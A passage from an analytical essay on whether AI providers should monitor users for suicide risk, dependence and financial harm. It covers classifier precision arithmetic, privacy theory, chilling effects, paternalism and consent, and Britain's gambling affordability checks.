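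Break reminders can also work with almost no loss of privacy. OpenAI added gentle suggestions to take a break during long sessions, though its October announcement doesn't specify how long a session has to be. A timer on the current session would be enough to trigger one, but a timer is crude. A programmer on a long project would get reminders, while someone who opens the app for five minutes, forty times a day, might never see one.

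Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could respond to repeated deference by asking for the user's own view before giving advice, or mention other sources of support when a user seems to be relying on it alone. These prompts are better targeted than a timer, but they depend on a record of earlier behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring could become surveillance, particularly if a company kept the signals as a profile or used them to increase engagement.

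### What an assistant can learn about money

Users already tell chatbots a lot about their finances. Robinson (2026) writes in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* that over 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance. Robinson is chief technology officer of Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States link their financial accounts through Plaid. The feature supports bank accounts, credit cards and investments at more than 12,000 institutions and shows users a dashboard of spending, subscriptions and upcoming payments, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026).

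The possible signals of financial harm become much stronger when a user links an account. The account could show frequent payments to betting sites, new loans just before payday or a run of large late-night purchases. These patterns can have innocent explanations, such as a shared account, a planned renovation or a birthday. A linked account also shows less than a gambling company's own indicators of harm, because it records deposits but not how the customer played.

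An AI assistant may have more context than a bank about why a user is making a payment. Suppose a user asks for help with a love letter to a fiancé they have never met, and a week later sends $4,000 abroad. The bank has only a record of a transfer that the customer approved, but the assistant also has the letter, and the two together suggest a romance scam. The couple could also be genuinely engaged and living in different countries. Even to check for a scam, the provider would need to combine the user's love letters with their bank records.

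Manipulation by someone close to the user is even harder to detect. A controlling partner may dictate the messages or share the account, so that the records look normal. Even a correct warning could be dangerous if the partner reads it.

The assistant can also be the source of the problem. Sharma and colleagues found users who treated Claude as a master or guru and sought its permission or instructions, including on financial decisions. A monitoring system built to catch outside scammers might not detect a user who lets the assistant make their financial decisions.

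A provider with access to transactions doesn't necessarily check them for harm, and users may not expect it to. Robinson's examples of questions people can ask are how to save for a child's tuition and how to pay off debt faster. Someone who links an account to ask such questions has asked for help with a budget. If the provider also used the data to check for a gambling problem without telling them at the start, that would be secondary use, even if the aim was to help them.

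## How often would the alarms be wrong?

A classifier can be right about 99% of users and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because so few users are in trouble.

The best available base rate for suicide risk is still OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no newer estimate.

### One million users

Suppose a provider monitors 1,000,000 users for a week. At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 of them show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Assume that the classifier flags 95% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, since OpenAI's announcement gives neither rate.

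The classifier finds 1,425 of the 1,500 and misses 75. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. That makes 11,410 flags, and only one in eight is correct.

| Assumed share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,425 | about 1,000 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 1,425 | about 100 | 93% |

Recall affects precision much less. If the classifier found all 1,500 people but still wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, its precision would rise only from 12.5% to 13.1%. Precision is lower for rarer harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same error rates, only about 6% of flags for those signs would be correct.

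The 1% assumption may be too pessimistic for OpenAI. If its system had wrongly flagged 1% of users, its estimate would have been above 1%, not 0.15%, unless the company corrected for the errors. But the 0.15% is still somewhat uncertain, because wrongly flagging even 0.1% of users could account for two-thirds of it if nobody corrected for the errors. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly.

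A test on real messages found a false-alarm rate between 0.1% and 1%. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) used text that teenagers had typed on their phones. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of the teenagers and found that 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found 86% of these, but only 36% of its flags were correct, and it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the other entries. A list of words and phrases designed for teenagers found the same share of suicide-related entries, and 57% of its flags were correct. The list did much worse in a younger, lower-risk group, which the researchers think was likely because only 0.06% of that group's entries concerned suicide.

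These rates are for single entries, and a provider that checks every message has many chances to be wrong about the same person. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and the errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has nearly a 5% chance of at least one flag.

### Who would check the flags?

Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes. If they recognised 90% of the correct flags and wrongly approved 10% of the others, precision would rise from 12.5% to 56%. But they would have to read the messages of all 11,410 people, including the 9,985 whom the software flagged by mistake.

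If applied to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the assumed classifier would flag about 10.3 million people a week. At three minutes a case, reviewing them all would take 513,000 hours, or nearly 13,000 people working 40 hours a week. A stranger would read the messages of about 9 million users a week because the classifier had flagged them by mistake. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the users it should not flag, the reviews would still require about 2,700 people.

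OpenAI's team seems to be far smaller than that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. A provider can reduce the number of reviews by raising the threshold for an alarm, or by reviewing only the accounts of people who opted in, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact.

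### From words to attempts

So far, a flag has counted as correct if the user showed indicators, whether or not they would attempt suicide. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 1 in 100 of the 1,500 users with indicators would, which is 15 people. About 14 of them would be among the 11,410 people the classifier flags. That means 0.12% of the people flagged, or about one in 800, would attempt suicide.

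Even if the classifier never flagged anyone without indicators, 99 out of 100 flagged users would still not make an attempt. To do better, it would have to predict who will make an attempt. Clinical researchers have been trying to do that for years with medical records, which hold far more history than most chats.

Models that predict suicide have performed poorly. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. In most of them, at most 1% of the people flagged died by suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 newer studies. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the models caught 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, and 6% to 17% of the people flagged had the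 predicted outcome. The researchers concluded that the models were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how one model would perform in different populations. They assumed that a high-risk result was ten times as common among people who went on to harm themselves as among those who didn't, which is slightly better than the models they reviewed. Among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and 66% of the model's high-risk results would be correct. In the general population, where 0.01% die by suicide in a year, 0.1% would be correct. The users of a general-purpose assistant are much closer to the general population.

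This is also a reason to be wary of impressive accuracy claims. Spittal and colleagues point out that researchers often test models on samples in which half the people had the outcome. In such a sample, the classifier assumed above would have a precision of 99%.

In a more hopeful review published a month later, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined 167 models and identified five that performed well on new data. They report the argument that clinicians who have to ration care need some way to assess risk, and that without a model they have only their own judgement. But only 14 of the 167 models had been tested externally, and every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias. The two reviews' findings are also more compatible than they seem, because Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked mainly at how well models rank people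 by risk and whether the predicted probabilities are realistic. A model can do both well and still have low precision when the outcome is rare.

Raising the threshold improves precision, but at a high price. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a model flagged the 5% of visits to mental health specialists with the highest risk scores. Those visits accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts, and 5.4% of the flagged patients made an attempt within 90 days. A model in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* flagged only the top 1%. Its precision was twice as high, at 11%, but it found only 18% of attempts. (The models differ, so the comparison is rough.)

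More detailed data barely helped in the second study. A simpler model, with less information about the timing of events in patients' records, had a precision of 10.4%, compared with 11.1% for the more detailed model. Asking people seems more promising. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, emergency department patients' own answers to questions predicted attempts better than their health records did. That is encouraging for privacy, because an assistant can ask a user questions without first building up a history of them.

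### Hints that software misses

A recall of 95% may be realistic for explicit statements, but it is probably too high for hints. OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit indicators, so someone who only mentions disappearing wouldn't be among the 1,500.

In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson calls this the "critical gap". In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Several American states now require "evidence-based" detection, but Hanson knows of no highly accurate method of predicting suicidal intent at scale outside clinical settings.

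Larger tests have found a similar pattern. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and collected three replies to each. Another model then rated the replies from harmful to fully appropriate, using a protocol designed by psychologists. Several models were generally reliable with explicit disclosures of a crisis, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies much more often than gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's model, which rarely did.

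The test is a limited guide to real products. Each model received a single message with no history and ran without the separate classifiers that companies use alongside their assistants. Most of the five models were small or fast versions, and the best current models may do better.

A study in *Psychiatric Services*, reported by Fortune (2025), also found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally refused the most dangerous questions about suicide but gave inconsistent answers to less extreme ones that could still lead to harm. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* summarises a separate experiment in which McBain and colleagues used 24 scenarios and asked versions of the same three chatbots to rate possible replies to a suicidal person. All three rated the replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Claude's ratings were still closer to the experts'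 than trained mental health professionals' ratings were, while Gemini's were about as far off as those of untrained school staff.

OpenAI reports that its safety summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. But that figure doesn't show how many cases the model still misses.

It is also hard to agree on what counts as a mistake. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Outsiders also don't know how often ChatGPT fails to send an alert to parents, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*.

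### Jokes, slang and other languages

Much of what teenagers write about suicide isn't a cry for help. Bloom and colleagues' staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of at-risk teenagers, and judged 53% to be about suicide. Of those, about a fifth were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the writer's own current, active and apparently sincere suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Roughly one flag in thirteen was therefore the kind that would worry a parent most.

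Other entries used slang that outsiders might not recognise, such as "kms" for "kill myself" or "sewerslidal" for "suicidal". Older word lists, which researchers had made for crisis text lines and online therapy, performed worse on these teenagers than either GPT-4o mini or the new list.

Software can fail completely in another language. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested classifiers on calls in Levantine Arabic. Two of them, one built for Arabic and one multilingual, labelled every call as at risk. This gave them perfect recall, but about two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and the helpline could not have used them to distinguish at-risk calls from the rest. Translating the calls into English preserved performance in some cases, though the researchers want this confirmed on other data.

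The clinical research has the same bias towards rich countries. Only 6% of the models and outside tests that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed came from beyond North America, Europe and Australia. Yet 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to World Health Organization figures that Saltz and Leibowicz cite. So a provider that applies one threshold worldwide can't assume that its error rates in Ohio also hold in Amman.

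### Does a false alarm matter?

If the only consequence of an alarm is a banner, there is a good argument for a low threshold, because a false positive does little harm and a missed suicide is a death. Many of the 1,425 people who show indicators but would never attempt suicide are still suffering, and might be glad of a helpline number.

Let *B* be the good that an intervention does when the flag is correct, *H* the harm it does when the flag is wrong, and *p* the precision. Intervening does more good than harm on average if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is equivalent to *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

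Suppose a warranted banner does 1,000 times as much good as an unwarranted one does harm. The provider then needs a precision of only about 0.1%, so the classifier's 12.5% is more than enough. An unwarranted police visit does much more harm than an unwarranted banner. If a warranted visit does ten times as much good as an unwarranted one does harm, the required precision is about 9%.

A police visit is meant to stop a suicide attempt, so the relevant precision is the share of flagged people who would otherwise make one, which is 0.12% rather than 12.5%. Sending the police to everyone flagged would mean about 11,400 visits per million users each week, and only 14 of them would be to people who would otherwise attempt suicide.

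These visits can do serious harm. People with experience of suicidal crises, among others, told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention is often fraught, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. A wrong label can also harm someone who is no longer in acute distress but ends up in the mental health system.

No company proposes to send the police in response to every flag. Meta's planned referrals to emergency services, for example, are for imminent risk, and should be right much more often than 0.12% of the time. A notice to a friend is more intrusive than a banner but less intrusive than a police visit.

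A provider therefore needs a separate threshold for each intervention. The strictest threshold will miss many people, just as the clinical model missed many when it flagged only the riskiest 1% of visits.

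## What does a person lose by being watched, and what could justify it?

Weighing the good of a correct flag against the harm of a wrong one leaves out everyone the software scans but doesn't flag. In the example of one million users, that is 988,590 people. Nothing happens to them, and most never think about the scanning. Whether they have lost anything depends on what privacy is, which philosophers and lawyers disagree about.

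### Three accounts of the same two months

A hypothetical user writes to an AI assistant after midnight for two months, loses the rent on a betting site, and one night wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. The provider's software labels the account "possible suicide risk", and the company notifies the user's brother.

Some philosophers define privacy as control over information about oneself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that view, the user lost some privacy when the company stored the messages, and much more when it told the brother. The loss would have been smaller if the user had picked the brother beforehand. The definition is less helpful for judging the scanning itself, because the user had to hand over the messages to get a reply.

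Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) instead proposes judging a flow of information by whether it suits the setting the information came from. Her *Privacy in Context* (2010) argues that people care more about information flowing appropriately than about restricting its flow. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan et al., 2025) breaks each flow into five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, the kind of information, and the rule for passing it on. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness changes the receiver and breaks the rule.

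Nobody has settled what kind of setting the midnight user is in. Notifying the brother is a betrayal if the assistant is like a diary, but may be appropriate if it is like a therapist, since Register and colleagues point out that therapists may break confidentiality when a client is in significant danger. Companies can also change the norm by ignoring it for long enough. If every assistant alerted relatives for ten years, people would come to expect it. Nissenbaum's method partly guards against this because it considers whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, such as a patient's health, as well as whether it breaks with custom.

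In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the American law professor Solove (2005) sorts privacy problems into kinds instead of looking for a single definition of privacy. Solove (2026) still defends the view that these problems share only a family resemblance, meaning they overlap but have no one feature in common. Four of the kinds are relevant to the midnight user.

| Problem | Meaning | The midnight user |
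|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording what someone does | Software checks every message |
| Aggregation | Combining separate pieces of information about a person | The hours, the lost rent and the skipped dinner become one picture |
| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | Messages about sleep become evidence about suicide risk |
| Intrusion | Disturbing someone's peace or solitude | The brother rings at two in the morning |

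This is the most practical of the three accounts for system designers because each problem has its own remedy. Deleting messages after a day would limit aggregation but not surveillance. A banner keeps the intrusion small, no matter how much the software processed before showing it.

### Does it count if only a machine reads?

Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in 2005 that machine processing of personal data can't in itself invade privacy, because a computer isn't sentient. In a passage quoted on Solove's blog TeachPrivacy, he adds that using computers to sift the data keeps people from reading most private information.

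Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, supports a similar conclusion with an example. You leave your diary in a café and return half an hour later to find that a stranger has kept it safe without opening it. You lost control of the diary during that time, but Macnish holds that you lost no privacy, because nobody learned anything about you. Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, concedes that automated processing can harm people, but argues that these are other kinds of harm and that other laws should deal with them. Ordinary users seem to share some of this intuition. According to *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, they distinguish sharply between disclosure to humans and disclosure to automated systems.

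A person can lose privacy even when only a computer reads their messages, because the computer can keep a record of them and text a relative. The usual reply is that worrying about this is like worrying about your dog seeing you naked, a comparison that Science Friday's *The Problem With Computer Surveillance* traces to a Google executive, but a dog can't pass on what it sees. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, considers it a side issue whether a human or a computer does the monitoring. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* warns that if machine reading never counts as an intrusion, anyone who wants to pry can have programs do it and truthfully claim that no human looked.

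The argument is also harder to make for a language model than for an old keyword filter. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a system merely acquires information, from strong access, in which someone perceives or understands it. They think AI systems may be capable of strong access relatively soon if understanding is enough for it. They consider this less likely if strong access requires consciousness, but they don't rule it out.

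Macnish seems right about the unopened diary, but protective monitoring is more like a case where the stranger can't read but has a machine that lights up red if a diary's owner is suicidal. Once the light comes on, she knows what the owner might least want known. So even on Macnish's account, a user loses privacy when a monitoring system's label reaches a reviewer or a relative, but not when it only triggers a banner.

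Unflagged users therefore lose little or no privacy in Macnish's sense, but they still face a risk. Macnish argues that losing control of information can be harmful, sometimes more harmful than having someone read it. In another version of the story, the stranger never opens the diary but pretends she has, and demands £100,000. Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* divides privacy harm into the unwelcome feeling of being watched and the use of information against the person it concerns, and software can cause both without anyone reading the information.

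### When software draws its own conclusions

People who tell a secret choose what to say, to whom and when. They lose those choices when a system infers the secret instead. Register and colleagues imagine a doctor who can read patients' minds. The doctor might use this power kindly, but patients would no longer decide what to reveal, and medicine normally depends on patients sharing information willingly.

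The midnight user never wrote "I am depressed" and may never have thought it. If the assistant suggests it first, the user might feel relieved, or might start to see every bad night as a symptom. People partly understand themselves through how others see them, so Register and colleagues count self-interpretation among the things privacy protects.

Inferences are also hard to control. A user can decide not to mention a diagnosis but can't easily avoid having a sleep pattern from which a model might infer it. Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* points out that privacy law has mostly concerned records, which people can look up, correct or delete, whereas a model can generate sensitive conclusions that people couldn't have foreseen.

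A wrong inference can expose a person more than a correct one, even though it reveals nothing true. On a strict access account, a novelist whom the software wrongly labels suicidal hasn't lost any privacy through the label itself. But people who learn of the label will treat the novelist accordingly, and to correct it the novelist has to disclose more, perhaps the manuscript or a doctor's letter. With the classifier assumed earlier, most flagged users would be wrongly labeled.

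The label can even help make itself come true. Solove's *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the problems of prediction. If friends become careful around someone they think is fragile and stop telling them bad news, that person may end up lonelier.

### Do people censor themselves?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the American government was monitoring internet use on a large scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as the one on dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the revelations. Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after, excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two conflicts in Gaza.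 This analysis showed an immediate drop of just under 25%.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that June, which leaves about ten percentage points that surveillance could explain. Penney compared the articles most likely to worry readers with articles about domestic security agencies. In one analysis, the first group lost 26% of its views and the second lost 19%, a small difference. After a correction for the dependence of each month's figures on the previous month's, the losses were 25% and 7%.

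The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but notes that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That move could explain a slow decline, but hardly a sudden drop in one month. A lasting effect is more doubtful, because an informal reanalysis that ran to 2019 found views growing at about their old rate again. But gaps in the older data make that comparison unreliable.

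Marthews and Tucker found that sensitive Google searches fell by about 5% around the same date. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that people in America's main trading partners also searched less for personally sensitive terms, such as "eating disorder". Those searches are closer to what people tell an assistant than articles about bombs are.

Priceonomics reported that Americans didn't cut back on personal searches. But the statistician Lumley (2014) described a similar fall in other privacy-sensitive searches in the American data, and concluded that either something else had caused the fall or people were worried about the government seeing their searches for porn. Priceonomics and Lumley may have been describing different versions of the study.

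Experiments give better evidence of cause. Festic, Buchi and colleagues randomly exposed 827 people to accounts of data surveillance at 19 points over six weeks. The participants became less comfortable looking for information and sharing opinions online, though that doesn't necessarily mean they did less of either. Reason describes an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which even some people who thought government surveillance was necessary were less likely to comment. So a user who approves of monitoring in a survey may still hold back in a conversation.

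Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) reports Penney's survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, many of whom expected to speak or write less about certain subjects if they knew the government was watching. The scenarios were hypothetical, and being watched by a spy agency is more frightening than being watched by a company that offers a helpline number.

The chatbot research that Register and colleagues review is mixed. People tend to confide more as they get used to an AI system, but discomfort and privacy worries can make them hold back. None of these studies measured what a provider most needs to know: how much suicidal people would cut back on what they tell an assistant once they learned that it could alert someone.

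### If people at risk stop talking

Monitoring can defeat its own purpose if the people it is meant to protect stop talking openly. Suppose 1,000 users are at risk, and a system that alerts relatives flags 800 of them. If one alert in ten prevents serious harm, the system helps 80 people.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 hear about the alerts and stop confiding in the assistant. The system flags 560 of the remaining 700 and helps 56. The 300 lose any benefit they were getting from the conversations, including the assistant's advice to call a helpline. If confiding would have prevented serious harm for one in ten of them, 30 people are worse off and the net benefit falls from 80 people to 26. If it would have prevented serious harm for one in five, 60 people are worse off, and the system harms more people than it helps.

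These numbers are invented, but they show roughly how many people at risk would have to go quiet before alerts did net harm. The figure is about 44% if alerts and conversations are equally helpful, and about 29% if conversations help twice as often.

A company might not notice if monitoring led some users to stop talking. Its system would still catch 80% of the people at risk who kept talking, and the number of flags would fall, as it would if users were feeling better. Those who went quiet might also be the ones with the most reason to worry, such as people who have already been hospitalized against their will.

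Uncertainty about the rules probably makes this worse. Register and colleagues point out that patients may find it hard to judge how readily an AI therapist would report them, and so tell it less. A provider can reduce this uncertainty by publishing its rule for sending alerts, but if the rule is very precise, people can also learn from it which words to avoid.

### Interfering for someone's own good

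John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or compulsion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Under this harm principle, a company may report a user who plans to attack a sheriff's office but not one who is a danger only to themselves. Mill made an exception for children. He had no objection to reasoning or pleading with people, which is roughly what a company does when it shows a helpline banner.

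The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is to make that person better off. Showing a user a banner barely interferes with their liberty or autonomy, and notifying a friend they nominated is something they consented to. Calling the police without asking meets all three conditions, provided the company is acting for the user's sake. If the company is mainly trying to avoid a lawsuit, a defence of paternalism doesn't apply.

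Mill also argued that a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg built on this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted soft paternalism, which allows interference when a dangerous choice isn't substantially voluntary, for example because of ignorance, intoxication or mental illness, and brief interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary. He rejected hard paternalism, which allows interference even with a fully voluntary choice.

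Most people would accept soft paternalism, but it doesn't fully justify a provider's monitoring. A principle that justifies grabbing someone on a bridge doesn't obviously justify filming every bridge in the country. Most of the people the software scans are making sound choices, so the provider has to show that scanning does them very little harm or that they agreed to it.

### Crisis, dependence and spending as impaired choices

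An acute suicidal crisis is the case that best fits soft paternalism. If a friend delays someone for a night, that person may no longer want to die the next morning. But not every wish to die is impaired or temporary. A terminally ill person may have thought about it calmly for years. When nobody can tell which kind of wish a person has, Feinberg's permission to find out whether a choice is voluntary still supports a brief intervention, but not a label that stays on the account for a year.

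Dependence fits the case for soft paternalism much less well. Someone who prefers an assistant to a dull dinner party has made their own choice, even if others may find it sad. Impairment becomes plausible when people keep trying to cut down and can't, or can't get through a day without the assistant. Even then, a provider that contacts a relative without first asking the user is hard to defend on soft paternalist grounds.

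The amount a person spends shows little about the quality of their choice. One person can lose £2,000 betting on horses and think it a good weekend, while another is borrowing at three in the morning to win back the rent. Chasing losses or a manic episode may impair choice enough to justify a pause. Fraud is closer to Mill's example of the unsafe bridge. The victim wants to send money to a fiancé, not a criminal, so a warning serves what they already want. If they understand the warning and still want to pay, stopping them starts to look like hard paternalism, unless they are so deceived that they haven't really taken the warning in.

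### Consent in advance

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to bind him tighter if he begged to be let go. The crew were following his own instructions when they ignored his pleas.

Advance consent could answer the objection that this monitoring is paternalistic. A user who has been through several crises might ask an assistant to contact a named friend if certain signs return. The user knows the danger from experience, makes the decision while well, and chooses who will be told.

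But Ulysses knew what danger he was preparing for. Someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets isn't thinking about a breakdown two years later, and may have fallen out with the friend by then. A user who can cancel the arrangement in the middle of a crisis isn't bound by it, but if the company blocks cancellation during a crisis, it needs a reliable way to distinguish a crisis from an ordinary change of mind. A short delay before cancellation takes effect might be a reasonable compromise, and existing products handle this choice in different ways.

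### The case for monitoring

The moral philosopher Peter Singer describes a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save the child by wading in and getting muddy. Almost everybody thinks the passer-by must do so. An AI company can be in a similar position when its servers hold a message about suicide and it could easily show the user a helpline number. The company also invited people to use its service, and its software already processes every word they write, which makes it more like a lifeguard than a passer-by. It could object that it doesn't know who is in danger unless it looks, but that wouldn't excuse a lifeguard who let someone drown because they weren't watching.

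A company whose product contributes to a user's harm owes that user more than a bystander does. The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that using assistants can make people lonelier, and OpenAI found that its own safeguards weakened in long conversations. A company that profits from users' attachment can't treat the resulting harm as the users' private matter.

Many users who survive a crisis might also be grateful later for an alert they would have refused at the time. Dworkin used the term "future-oriented consent" for a similar hope, that children will come to welcome the restrictions their parents impose. Someone the company wrongly flags can complain afterwards, but if it respects privacy too strictly, a user could die and be unable to exercise the right it was protecting.

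This is a strong case, and it seems close to decisive for a banner, but it weakens as the intervention becomes more intrusive. Singer's passer-by ruins only their own clothes, whereas a company that sends conversations to reviewers also sacrifices other people's privacy. Harm caused by the product is first a reason to fix the product, which a company can often do without monitoring individual users. Thank-you messages also give a biased picture, because they come from people who survived and were glad of the call, not from those who stopped confiding in the company.

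The company also has a conflict of interest. Macnish uses the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's way of sorting risky decisions by who decides, who bears the burden and who benefits. If the company decides while the user both bears the burden and benefits, monitoring resembles a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. But the company may also benefit, from fewer lawsuits or from data it can use elsewhere. The larger its share of the benefit, the closer monitoring comes to the arrangement Macnish considers often the most ethically troubling, in which the decision-maker benefits and someone else bears the burden.

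### Is accepting the terms enough?

A provider can answer that users accepted terms of service that mention monitoring, and that anyone who dislikes the terms can use another service. People do consent to things they only partly understand, such as operations that few patients could explain.

A surgical patient, however, knows that an operation is about to happen, and someone has explained the main risks. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer policies can't fix the usual form of online consent, because people can't grasp all the relevant facts when they agree. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* quotes the same essay's point that people don't read privacy policies and "realistically could not read them even if they wanted to". Inference makes the problem worse, because nobody who clicks "accept" can know what software will conclude from two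 months of messages they haven't yet written.

Relying on the terms also lets the company set its own standard. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, firms answer mainly for breaking promises in their own privacy policies. A company can therefore limit what it has to answer for by promising less. Nissenbaum would instead set rules for each setting about what a service may collect and whom it may tell, regardless of what the user agreed to.

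Terms of service are still worth publishing because journalists and regulators can use them to check what a company does. They also count as notice to users who read them. For a step as serious as contacting a relative, asking users separately and letting them refuse without losing the service comes much closer to consent.

### A test in five questions

Courts have their own tests of whether an interference is proportionate. The ethical test below applies to one intervention at a time, because scanning may be acceptable if it leads to a banner but not if it leads to a call to the police. A "no" to any question counts against that intervention, though a milder one may still pass.

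1. **Is the harm serious?** Death and the loss of someone's home are. Long hours with an assistant aren't, unless they are damaging the rest of the person's life.

2. **Does detection work well enough for this intervention?** The more harm a wrong flag would do, the higher the precision has to be. The provider also has to count the people who stop confiding, and it can't find them in its own flags.

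3. **Is this the least intrusive means that would work?** The provider should have evidence that better replies and banners fall short before it pays reviewers to read conversations or contacts a relative.

4. **Has the provider ruled out other uses?** A warning sign that it collects to prevent a suicide shouldn't help it to sell advertising, train a model or set an insurance premium. A promise is weaker than deleting the data, because a new owner or a court order can undo a promise.

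5. **Can the person find out and object?** The user should know beforehand that the system exists, learn of a flag that had consequences, and be able to get a wrong label removed. In an emergency there may be good reason to delay telling them, for example if a warning might make things worse that night, but the reason expires with the emergency.

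## What have Britain's gambling checks shown?

Online gambling companies in Britain have to monitor all their customers for signs of harm. In *Financial risk assessments update*, Rhodes (2026), a director at the regulator, the Gambling Commission, lists the indicators they must use. These include patterns of spending, time spent gambling, use of gambling management tools, and account details such as multiple or changing payment methods. None of these shows whether a customer who has deposited £4,000 since Friday is rich or three months behind with the mortgage.

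Two newer checks use information from outside the company. One has been in force since August 2024, and the Commission approved the other in July 2026 after a long pilot. The Commission set what triggers each check and what the company may learn from it, whereas AI providers mostly decide both for themselves.

### Public records and credit files

A financial vulnerability check looks for serious money trouble in public records. These records cover bankruptcy, court judgments over debts, and formal arrangements such as debt relief orders (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026, *Financial vulnerability checks*). From 30 August 2024, gambling companies had to run the check once a customer's net deposits (money paid in minus money taken out) reached £500 in 30 days. The threshold fell to £150 on 28 February 2025.

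The Commission first proposed a broader check, with thresholds of £125 in net losses over a month or £500 over a year, which it expected to reach about 20% of accounts, according to the Gambling Commission's *Background*. After a consultation, it dropped the yearly threshold. It also decided not to require companies to consider a customer's postcode or job title, according to its *Summary of checks overall*. Leaving these out made the check fairer as well as narrower, because a postcode gives more information about a customer's neighbours than about the customer.

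In the three months after the £500 rule began, companies checked an average of 7% of their active accounts. The lower threshold presumably reaches more people, but the Commission hasn't yet reported how many. Some customers below £500 were checked too, because the rule sets only the latest point at which a company must check. Webster and Sutcliffe found that 36% of companies ran the check sooner, in some cases when a customer registered. A person who wants to bet £5 on the Grand National may therefore have their name compared with the insolvency records.

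A financial risk assessment uses more sensitive data and applies only to much heavier spending. Credit reference agencies hold lenders' reports on how people repay their debts. When a customer crosses the spending threshold, an agency gives the gambling company an overall rating and tells it whether the customer has defaults (debts the lender doesn't expect to recover), multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan. The company can't see the customer's bank account or other raw account data.

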